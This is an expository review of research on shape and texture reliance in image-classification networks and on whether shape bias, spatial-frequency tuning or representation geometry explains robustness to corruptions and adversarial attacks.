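A photographed cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network can name it correctly from either. The shape-bias score measures which cue the network follows when the two conflict, but not how much accuracy it would lose if one cue were removed from an ordinary photograph. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, call the first property cue preference and the second feature reliance.

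The table uses invented counts to show how far they can come apart.

| Test, with 100 images each | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images: answers naming the shape class | 20 | 10 |
| Cue-conflict images: answers naming the texture class | 60 | 30 |
| Shape bias | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary photographs: correct answers | 90 | 90 |
| The same photographs without texture | 81 | 45 |
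| The same photographs without shape | 36 | 81 |

Networks A and B have the same shape-bias score, which indicates a preference for texture. But A keeps 90% of its accuracy without texture and only 40% without shape, so it mainly needs shape on ordinary photographs, while B mainly needs texture. A network could also recognise cats equally well from the outline alone or the fur alone. Removing one cue would then reduce its accuracy only slightly, yet it might still strongly prefer one of them when the two point to different answers.

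### What the conflict images contain

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the original test. The textures contain some shape information, they cover the background as well as the object, and the human observers answered by clicking icons that showed outlines.

Style transfer copies local patterns, which can include contours, pieces of silhouettes and colours. One test image is a boat with the texture of a chair. If a network answers "chair", it may have recognised part of a chair by its shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* supports this objection with data from ImageNet-trained networks. The networks' per-class accuracy on the supposed textures correlated with their per-class accuracy on images that contained only shape, such as silhouettes and edge drawings.

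In the same study, 22 people tried to name both the shape class and the texture class of the original images. They were right about the shape 78% of the time and about the texture only 42%. They also often disagreed about the textures. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. So in many of the original trials, shape may have been the only cue the observers could identify.

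The background matters because convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 combine local evidence from across the image. Suppose a cat's outline gives such a network 6 units of evidence for "cat", and elephant skin gives it 1 unit for "elephant" for every tenth of the image the skin covers. If the skin covers only the cat, which fills three tenths of the image, the evidence favors "cat" by 6 to 3. If the skin covers the whole image, the evidence favors "elephant" by 10 to 6, although the network weighs the cues the same way in both cases.

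Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested this by fading the background of the original images to white in six steps. They also replaced the naming task with one closer to the experiments on children. Each trial had an anchor image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. They counted a shape decision if the network's response to the anchor, in the last layer before the output, was closer to its response to the shape match than to the texture match.

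With the full background, a standard ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of trials. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. Vision transformers reached 70% to 80% shape choices, and every network chose shape more often as the background faded. The supervised networks showed a similar pattern under the original naming procedure.

But an untrained ResNet-50 also strongly favoured shape. The two images with the same shape had identical outlines in the same position, so pixel overlap could have made the network's responses to them similar. Tartaglini and her co-authors therefore moved and resized the objects, and the trained networks still favoured shape. With unfamiliar shapes in random positions, the untrained network fell to chance. However, the trained networks also favoured shape less, and some favoured texture when the objects were large.

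The background cannot explain the whole difference between people and networks, because people chose shape almost every time on the same images. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the answer icons may have nudged people towards shape, or that networks have trouble separating an object from its background. A later experiment makes the icons a less likely explanation. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026), 125 students answered by pressing keys, without icons. On objects with only an outline and a misleading texture, they were right 87% of the time when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture. The students were following instructions rather than choosing freely, but the result shows that people are better at identifying shape than texture even without icons.

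### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance directly by removing one kind of information from ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 classes. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupted global shape, the overall arrangement of the object. Using a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, the form of the object's parts. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges, reduced texture, and converting the photograph to grey removed colour.

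Each of the 20 participants saw a given photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They then chose from 16 class names listed alphabetically, or clicked "not clear". The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer or network | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
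|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost only a fifth of its accuracy without texture but almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training reduced the loss from removing local shape in the same architecture, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, did slightly better still. MobileNetV3, also a newer network, did not improve. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came closest to human results.

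Several choices affect these numbers. The experimenters mostly selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which may favour the cues that ResNet-50 uses. They also counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. When they used the network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape rather than 28%, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost the same as people. Many modern training recipes also erase or swap patches of the training images, so newer networks may have been trained on images similar to shuffled tiles.

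Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only the seams of a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the seams alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The artificial edges can therefore explain much of the loss, but not all of it.

People may still use global shape even though they kept 97% of their accuracy without it. Each tile in a 3-by-3 grid is about 75 pixels wide, which is large enough to contain a cat's whole head, and people can identify a cat from its head alone. When several cues in an image are each enough to identify the object, removing one shows only that the observer can manage without it.

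### Comparing equal amounts of damage

The comparison between shape and texture also depends on the changes being equally severe. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture, while shuffling on a 6-by-6 grid left 18% of the shape. Shuffling might have reduced accuracy more partly because it changed the image more.

Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this by measuring how much each change blurred the differences between classes. They described every image with a fixed set of simple pattern measurements and computed $J$, the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. The damage from a change is then

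$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 4 to 3, for example, the index is 0.25. Gaussian blur reduced texture, and grid distortion disrupted shape by bending the image smoothly instead of cutting it into tiles. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

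The new result also has problems. Blur weakens contours too, so part of the loss may come from damage to shape. Smooth bending leaves most small parts recognisable, whereas shuffling on a fine grid cuts through them, so the two studies removed different kinds of shape. The index also depends on the chosen measurements, which record roughly where in the image each pattern occurs. If moving a pattern lowers the index's estimate of class differences more than it impairs a network's recognition, the index will overstate the damage from the distortion, and the network will appear to rely on shape less than it does.

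### Testing each cue by itself

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* presents REFINED-BIAS, a test that uses separate images for shape and texture instead of putting cues in conflict or removing them. A network can therefore do well on both, on one or on neither.

The images come from 20 ImageNet classes, with 300 photographs each. Ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberries and cheetahs, have a distinctive texture. To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. Human reviewers discarded unclear results. In a test with 66 people, agreement was 0.98 on the shape images and 0.79 on the texture images, compared with 0.29 on the original set's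 texture images.

The score also changes. A network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes for each image, and its sensitivity to a cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image $i$ and $N$ is the number of images. A correct class in first place adds 1 to the sum, one in second place adds 0.5 and one in hundredth place adds 0.01. Near misses therefore count for something, and weak texture recognition can't raise the shape result.

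The study compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training. The table shows four of them.

| Training | Shape bias, original test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| A1, a long modern recipe | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial, with large perturbations | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

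The ranking changes a lot. The adversarially trained network has the highest shape bias of all 32 networks but the lowest shape sensitivity. The A1 network has a slightly lower shape bias than the standard one, even though it recognises contours much better, because its recognition of texture also improved. Training on stylised images raised both shape measures, so in this case the shape-bias score correctly indicated the direction of the change.

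These results don't make REFINED-BIAS a neutral standard. Its designers validated it partly by checking that adversarial training did not change the preference for shape, as they expected, but such a test should help find out whether that expectation is right. The results also depend on the chosen classes. When the designers used classes without an especially distinctive shape or texture, most of the expected differences were no longer statistically significant, and adversarial training did have a significant effect. White lines on black are unlike photographs, so low shape sensitivity may partly reflect trouble with drawings.

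### The gap between people and networks

Defenders of the original finding can reply that people recognize objects by shape better than standard networks do, even in images made without style transfer. Cutler and colleagues tested this with 100 three-dimensional computer models of objects in ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and helmets. They covered each model with textures from other objects and rendered it from 12 directions on a black background. One set of 120,000 images showed only textured silhouettes. A matching set added shading and the shadows that parts of an object cast on each other.

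On the silhouettes, five networks named the shape correctly 35% of the time on average and the texture 27% of the time. People were asked to name the shape and did so correctly 87% of the time. That instruction doesn't explain the gap, because the networks would still score lower than people if every texture answer counted as correct.

Shading raised the networks' accuracy on shape to about 45% and lowered their texture answers to 19%. By the usual formula, their average shape bias rose from 56% to 70%. Flat silhouettes therefore understate how well networks can use shape. But most of these networks favoured shape even on silhouettes, so networks can have a clear gap in ability without preferring texture.

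People and networks also used the shading differently. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% on unusual views, such as an elephant from behind, but made no significant difference on familiar views. Networks gained 12 percentage points on familiar views and 8 on unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern.

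Some of the networks' difficulty comes from the output step. Cutler and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on the shaded images. Its accuracy on shape rose from 62% to at least 95%, so the earlier layers already carried the information in a form that a flat boundary could use. But the training and test images showed the same 100 models, so the new layer may have learned to recognise those particular objects.

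The gap between people and networks also appears on edge drawings. People identified 99% of the shape images in REFINED-BIAS, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 46%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because people chose from a given set of classes after seeing sample photographs, whereas the networks chose among 1,000 classes. People also did far better than the models of the time on the hidden shapes in IllusionBench.

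The best evidence about global shape comes from image pairs called object anagrams. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both objects, so recognising individual patches isn't enough. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs.

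Two vision transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy scored very differently on this test. One, trained only on labelled images, solved 24% of the pairs, while SigLIP, trained with captions, solved 78%. The best of the 86 models approached human performance, so not all networks are far worse than humans at using global shape. Doshi and colleagues also examined DINOv2, which learned without labels and solved 61%. When they restricted the middle layers so that each small region of the image could exchange information only with its close neighbours, the score dropped sharply. It hardly changed when they blocked only the close neighbours.

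Adversarial training and training on stylised images both raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all models, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A network with a high shape bias is therefore more likely to use global shape well, but the score is weak evidence about any single network.

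### Where texture ends and local shape begins

The original cue-conflict score is still useful for ranking networks. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) compared it with a measure that doesn't use style transfer. To test shape, they smoothed each photograph along its edges but not across them, which flattens surfaces and keeps strong contours. To test texture, they divided the image area into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the photograph. Across 43 networks, the balance between accuracy on the two sets of images ranked the networks much as the cue-conflict score did, with a rank correlation of 0.905.

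The score can therefore show which networks rely more on large contours and which rely more on small pieces of an image. To interpret a difference in scores, researchers also need the separate counts of shape and texture answers, and a test such as the anagrams if they want to know about global shape. The agreement between the two measures doesn't show whether the small pieces supply texture or local shape.

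Heinert and colleagues treat recognition of jumbled image pieces as evidence that a network uses texture, while Burgert and colleagues treat failure on them as evidence that it uses local shape. Both studies used pieces roughly 40 pixels across. A ResNet-101 recognised 85% of Heinert's jumbled images, but the standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy on Burgert's. These figures are not directly comparable because the networks, photographs and scoring rules differed.

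Shuffling cannot separate reliance on local shape from reliance on texture, as BagNet-33 illustrates. This network cannot use the arrangement of its 33-by-33-pixel squares, so it is close to what people mean by a texture-based network. The tiles in Burgert and colleagues' 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel square placed at random on the shuffled image has an under 3% chance of fitting inside a single tile. Nearly all the squares BagNet-33 uses would therefore contain a seam between tiles. If its accuracy fell as a result, the experiment would count the drop as reliance on local shape. With 9-pixel squares, about two thirds would fit inside a tile.

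Bilateral filtering can hide a network's reliance on texture. A zebra's stripes are a texture because similar stripes repeat across its flank, but each stripe also has strong edges, which the filter is designed to preserve. A network that recognises zebras by their stripes could therefore do well on the filtered image and seem not to need texture. In principle, repetition distinguishes texture from local shape, but a network that detects an eye in a small patch may respond in the same way to one eye in a face and to a region filled with eyes.

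## Does raising shape bias by itself raise robustness?

The best-known evidence that raising shape bias raises robustness comes from Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with painted textures. Networks trained on both this dataset and ordinary photographs relied more on shape and withstood most corruptions better. But the painted textures both made texture useless for guessing the label and exposed the networks to a much wider range of colours, contrasts and local patterns. This variety alone could have produced the robustness, with shape bias as a by-product.

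### Corruptions: edge maps and painted styles

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, tested the by-product view by teaching networks shape without the variety. They used an edge-detecting network to trace the contours in each photograph, then reduced the result to an edge map, a two-tone line drawing without textures such as fur or brushstrokes.

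Mummadi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on about 25,800 images from 20 ImageNet classes. They trained most networks first on one kind of altered image, then on a mixture of altered images and ordinary photographs. To stop networks from learning texture from the ordinary photographs, they also used style randomisation, which replaces the mean and spread of each channel inside the network with random values. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results.

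The table shows the number of answers of each type on 100 cue-conflict images and the shape bias calculated from them with the usual formula. The last column shows accuracy averaged over 15 corruptions at five levels of severity.

| Altered images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7 |
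| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps more than quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by almost three points. Painting styles onto the edge maps raised that accuracy by about ten points. Blending the stylised edge maps with the original photographs raised it by another seven points and gave the best result, although the number of shape answers fell from 55 to 22.

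Mummadi and colleagues compared networks by their number of shape answers. By that measure, the network trained on edge maps ranks above the one trained on stylised photographs. The order is reversed under the usual shape-bias score, because the network trained on stylised photographs gave almost no texture answers. Their conclusion holds under both measures, since the rank correlation with corruption accuracy across the six networks is −0.14 for shape answers and 0.26 for the score, and six networks are too few to distinguish either from zero.

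Edge maps also harmed the four other networks tested on the 20 classes, with losses of 0.5 to 7 points. Training on edge maps before stylised photographs always increased the number of shape answers and reduced corruption accuracy. With 200 classes, for example, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 47.7%.

### Stylisation as data augmentation

Mummadi and colleagues think stylised photographs help because they are strong data augmentation. A stylised photograph of a lemur still resembles a natural image, but its colours, contrast and fine texture differ from one copy to the next. To label all the copies correctly, the network must rely less on features that change with the style. Noise, fog and compression disturb many of the same features, so the network also classifies images with these corruptions more accurately. Its shape bias rises because outlines mostly survive stylisation, but any other stable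 feature would help in the same way. Edge maps, by contrast, provide only one version of each photograph, and it looks nothing like a natural image.

Two further results fit this account. Borrowing styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as borrowing them from paintings. Among the blend proportions tested, accuracy was highest when the images kept a balance of natural detail and added style.

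Another experiment suggests that standard networks already detect shape but give it little weight. Each normalisation layer rescales every channel with two learned numbers. Mummadi and colleagues retrained only these numbers on stylised images and froze the rest of a standard network. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, although the network had learned no new filters. When they retrained the same numbers on blurred photographs, accuracy on blur rose from 43% to 77%. The blur result isn't a fair test of robustness, because the network was trained on the same corruption, but the experiment shows that reweighting existing features may be enough to change either measure substantially.

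A critic could object that the edge-map networks learned shape only for line drawings. The ResNet-18 did learn to recognise drawings, scoring 77.9% on edge maps of new photographs, compared with 18.5% for the standard network. But in the second stage of training, errors on edge maps counted only a hundredth as much as errors on photographs, because a larger weight reduced ordinary accuracy. The network may therefore have learned separate features for drawings and photographs.

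A newer experiment avoids this problem by showing the network only photographs. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's predictions as well as the correct labels. The student, a ResNet-34, trained on photographs, while each teacher had trained on a different version of the same images. One teacher had trained on edge maps. Another had trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and so responds strongly to contours. A third had trained on imitation event data, made by subtracting one altered copy of a photograph from another.

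The table compares these students with networks trained in other ways. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches tests shape recognition, and the last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when the experimenters added very fine-grained noise.

| Training | Accuracy on sketches (%) | Loss from fine noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7 | 29.6 |
| Edge-map teacher | 27.9 | 35.5 |
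| Event-camera teacher | 28.1 | 12.2 |
| Imitation-event teacher | 20.5 | 10.7 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 30.8 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial | 21.3 | 1.5 |

The edge-map teacher improved recognition of sketches but made the student more vulnerable to noise, and the imitation-event teacher did the opposite. Better shape recognition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for resistance to fine noise. The event-camera teacher improved both sketch recognition and noise resistance. On ImageNet-C, its student kept more of its accuracy than the standard network did under heavy JPEG compression, but less under heavy pixelation, which breaks up contours.

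Some researchers still try to increase shape bias to improve corruption robustness, as in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025). Such a method may well work, but to show that shape is the reason, they would need to compare it with training that adds similar variety without favouring shape.

### Corruptions: comparisons across many networks

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The amount of training data had the largest effect on robustness. Standard architectures became far more robust when trained on 14 million to 940 million images instead of about one million. One of them, Noisy Student, beat people by a large margin overall, even though no network matched the human shape bias. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds.

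In these tests, three SimCLR networks, which are trained without labels, were unusually robust to noise and low contrast. Ordinary networks trained with labels and the same image augmentations were just as robust, so the advantage came from the augmentations rather than from training without labels.

The clearest evidence against shape bias as an explanation of robustness came from five adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Networks with stronger adversarial training had higher shape bias but lower accuracy on randomly degraded images. Rotating the images by 90 degrees reduced the networks' accuracy by about 50%.

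These networks are now old, and their successors were trained on far more data. More data can also raise shape bias, which makes their effects on robustness hard to separate, but more data doesn't always raise it. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) cites a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images that performed better than the standard network on most tests but had the same shape bias, 0.21.

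To remove differences in data and architecture, one study compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet, each by a different method. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on corrupted and naturally difficult photographs, but it correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, paintings and other images that lack ordinary textures. Across all 48, networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

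Across 43 image classifiers, Heinert and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.79 between shape bias and robustness to changes such as blur, noise and low contrast. This doesn't show that raising shape bias by itself raises robustness, because the networks also differed in architecture, size and training data, and a large, well-trained network tends to do better on many tests at once.

They also found a better predictor, which rewards a network for recognising objects from either cue:

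$$R = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

$Q_S$ is accuracy on images with smoothed textures, $Q_T$ is accuracy on images cut into jumbled pieces, and $Q_O$ is accuracy on the originals. The rank correlation between $R$ and robustness was 0.95. For example, a large ConvNeXt scored 0.84 on the smoothed images, 0.97 on the jumbled ones and 0.996 on the originals, which gives it an $R$ of 0.91, while a version of CLIP had an $R$ of 0.80. The ConvNeXt had a much lower shape bias than CLIP (0.35 against 0.56), but it kept 78% of its accuracy under corruption, while CLIP kept 70%.

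The result suggests that a network is more robust when it can use a second cue if the first is unavailable. However, $R$ itself measures accuracy on altered images, so one would expect it to predict accuracy on other altered images. The pattern also reversed in 23 networks that label every pixel of a scene. On two datasets, the best versions of Heinert and colleagues' own shape-bias measure had correlations of 0.81 and 0.75 with robustness, compared with 0.57 for the best versions of $R$. Shape may matter more when the task is to find an object's boundaries.

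### Adversarial attacks

The correlation between shape bias and robustness looks more favourable for adversarial attacks. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 networks on 105 tests of performance and similarity to human or animal vision. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods, using perturbations of up to one brightness step per pixel. Average similarity to biological vision predicted robustness poorly, but at the largest perturbation size, scores on tests of shape bias were among the strongest individual predictors.

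Hoak and colleagues conclude that networks which classify by shape will be more robust. But the networks they studied included adversarially trained ones, and adversarial training raises both shape bias and robustness, so the two could correlate even if neither affected the other. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore analysed adversarially trained networks separately. Among the other networks, shape bias had no significant correlation with adversarial robustness. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness was highest at a shape bias of about 0.5 and lower on either side. This pattern is hard to interpret because those networks differed only in the type and size of the attacks used in training, and attack size could have determined both shape bias and robustness.

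In the distillation experiments, too, shape bias and robustness did not always rise together. Kihara and colleagues summarised robustness as the area under a curve of accuracy against perturbation size. The standard network scored 6.2, the event-camera student 8.9, and the imitation-event student 10.2, although this last student was the worst at recognising sketches. An adversarially trained network scored 24.1. With a longer, modern training recipe, the event-camera student still did better on the shape test than a standard network trained the same way, but it was no longer more robust to adversarial perturbations. No perturbation was larger than one brightness step, so the results are little evidence about stronger attacks.

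### The band of detail that people use

If people rely on shape, they might do so by using only some levels of detail. Vision scientists describe detail by its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern of 28 cycles repeats every 8 pixels and a pattern of 56 cycles repeats every 4. A doubling of frequency is called an octave.

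Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which spatial frequencies 14 people and 76 networks needed to recognise objects in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They converted photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20% and added noise confined to one octave of spatial frequency at a time. For each octave, they found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. An observer depends on an octave if weak noise there is enough to reduce accuracy to that level. They fitted a bell curve to these thresholds to estimate the centre and width of the frequency band that each observer uses.

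People used a band of spatial frequencies one octave wide in the middle of the range, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found a similarly narrow band for reading letters. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise coarser or finer than the human band can make a network fail while hardly affecting people.

Networks with narrower spatial-frequency bands had a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and bandwidth, centre frequency and sensitivity together accounted for 51%. This supports the idea that shape bias has a basis in spatial frequency. But adversarial training made the band wider, and the most robust of the adversarially trained networks had the least human bandwidths. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggested that narrowing the band might make networks more robust, and called for experiments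 to test whether the relationship was causal.

### Phase scrambling

Shao and colleagues ran such an experiment on adversarial robustness. They started from the 0.98 correlation between robustness and reliance on the human band in their brain-guided and control networks.

They measured reliance by attacking each network and splitting the perturbations into octave-wide frequency bands. An attack can change the image only by a limited amount and should concentrate that change where the network is most sensitive, so a larger share of the perturbation in one octave indicates greater reliance on it. Reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image also correlated with robustness (0.87), while reliance on the highest-frequency octave correlated negatively with it (−0.81).

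The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Each network's shares add up to 100%, so a network that relies less on the finest octave must rely more on others. The analysis also compares only ten networks with a baseline. Their robustness mostly follows the order of the brain areas that guided them, so any other property that changes steadily along the ventral stream would also correlate with robustness.

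Shao and colleagues used phase scrambling to change frequency reliance without using brain data. Any image can be written as a sum of striped waves, each with an amplitude (the strength of its stripes) and a phase (their position). The outline of a cat's back appears where the edges of many stripes line up. Shifting the waves at random destroys the outline but leaves the contrast at each frequency unchanged.

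The experimenters shifted only the waves outside a chosen band. For the wave at frequency coordinates $(u,v)$, the new phase is

$$\phi'(u,v) = \angle\Big(M(u,v)\,e^{i\phi(u,v)} + \big(1-M(u,v)\big)\,e^{i\phi_r(u,v)}\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the original phase, $\phi_r$ is a random one, and $\angle$ gives the angle of a complex number. The mask $M$ is 1 where the wave stays in place, 0 where its position is random, and between 0 and 1 at the borders of the band. If the mask protects 28 to 56 cycles, the useful information that remains about the cat is mostly in that band, and the network has to learn to use it.

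Blurring would be less precise because it removes contrast as well as structure, and a typical blur preserves part of the human band along with the lower frequencies. If a network became more robust after training on blurred images, the improvement could come from either range.

Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 classes, five networks per condition, with 30% or 50% of the training images scrambled. They checked that the networks had shifted their reliance to the intended band, then attacked the networks on unaltered photographs. Choosing the band directly let the researchers separate its effect from the other changes that brain guidance makes. If relying on the human band made the guided networks robust, increasing that reliance should have produced at least part of the same gain.

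Networks biased towards the human band were less robust than the baseline, and the larger share of scrambled images reduced their robustness further. Biasing networks towards both the human band and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. For networks biased towards the lower frequencies alone, the paper's results section describes slight improvements, but its methods section describes all the frequency-biased networks as comparable to the baseline or worse. Any gain was therefore small relative to the large shift in which frequencies the networks relied on.

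The experimenters also scrambled only the human band. Robustness fell, but it fell further when they scrambled only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. The human band is therefore somewhat useful to a network, but not uniquely important. Its near-perfect correlation with robustness probably arose because brain guidance changed both.

This experiment tested only adversarial attacks, so the human band could still matter for robustness to corruptions. It also changed frequency reliance through the training images, while the brain's frequency preferences may come partly from how its neurons are built. Earlier researchers had improved adversarial robustness by placing a fixed blurring layer in front of a network. Shao and colleagues point out that such a layer also changes the gradients attackers use, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

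### Have these experiments changed the use of global shape?

Defenders of the shape explanation can reply that edge maps and frequency bands are not shape. The human band contains a cat's outline, but also its whiskers and the pattern of its fur. According to Shao and colleagues, frequency training teaches a network which frequencies to use, but not which features to extract from them. Most of their frequency-biased networks were hardly more similar to the human brain than the baseline.

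Across Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks, preferences for shape and for low frequencies also had a correlation of 0.66, but a stronger preference for shape did not always come with a stronger preference for low frequencies. The network trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 0.81 but kept only 56% of its accuracy on coarse, low-frequency images, while the standard network had a shape bias of 0.21 and kept 63%.

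The same reply is harder to apply to edge maps. A network could recognise a line drawing from small fragments, such as the point of an ear, without using their overall arrangement. To test this, Mummadi and colleagues cut photographs into an 8-by-8 grid and shuffled the tiles. Of the photographs that all the networks had recognised when intact, the standard ResNet-50 still recognised 51% and the edge-map version only 14%. The edge-map network therefore depended more on the arrangement of the tiles, or at least on unbroken contours, yet it was less robust to corruptions.

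The reply is strongest against the comparisons across many networks, which rely on the cue-conflict score. Stylised and adversarial training both raise that score, but they had little effect on performance on object anagrams, in which the same patches form two different objects. If those networks never learned to use global shape, their results are not evidence that it is useless. But then the robustness gained from stylised images could not come from global shape either, which weakens the original case for shape.

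An experiment with anagrams could test this reply. One group of networks would train partly on anagrams, whose labels depend only on how the patches are arranged. A control group would train on the same number of images, with equally varied patches that do reveal the label. Experimenters would use new anagrams to confirm that only the first group had improved at recognizing global shape, then test both groups on unfamiliar corruptions and, separately, on strong attacks. If using global shape causes robustness, the first group should do better, and its lead should grow with the share of anagrams in training. If the variety of the training images matters instead, both groups should improve equally.

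A second experiment could stop a network that already uses global shape from using it. Blocking communication between distant image regions sharply reduced DINOv2's anagram score. If using global shape makes the network more robust to corruption, the same blocking should reduce its accuracy by a larger proportion on corrupted photographs than on clean ones.

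## Does manifold geometry cause robustness or accompany it?

### The problem of circularity

Dapello and colleagues tested the manifold explanation by attacking a set of photographs, recording four networks' responses in the last layer before the output, and measuring the capacity of the resulting class manifolds. Capacity closely followed accuracy across networks and attack strengths.

This is weak evidence that geometry causes robustness, because both measurements depend on how well flat boundaries separate the classes in that layer. When an attack pushes cat images over to the elephant side, accuracy falls, and capacity falls too because the cat manifold now overlaps the elephant manifold. The measurements can differ, since an attack that shifted every point by the same amount could cause errors while leaving the classes just as separable. But capacity on attacked images adds little information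 beyond accuracy on those images, and Dapello and colleagues used the match only to check that their measure was sensitive to attacks.

A better test is whether a network's geometry on clean photographs predicts its accuracy on altered ones, because the two wouldn't agree simply from being measured on the same images. An even better test would be to change the geometry and see whether accuracy changes too.

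### Compact classes in fragile networks

If compact, well-separated manifolds were enough for robustness, some very fragile networks ought to be robust. When training continues long after a network labels every training image correctly, the points for each class shrink towards a single point. The class centres also move as far apart as they can, until every pair is separated by the same angle. This is called neural collapse. With $C$ classes, and directions measured from the average of all the centres, the cosine of that angle is

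$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For ten classes this is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees.

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on small photographs for 400 passes through the data, long enough for neural collapse, then attacked the training images by changing pixel values by up to eight brightness steps. Such attacks can reduce a standard network's accuracy to zero. When an attack targeted a particular wrong class, the network's representations of the attacked images pointed almost exactly toward that class's centre. The wide gaps between classes gave no protection because the network amplified a tiny change in the pixels enough to cross them.

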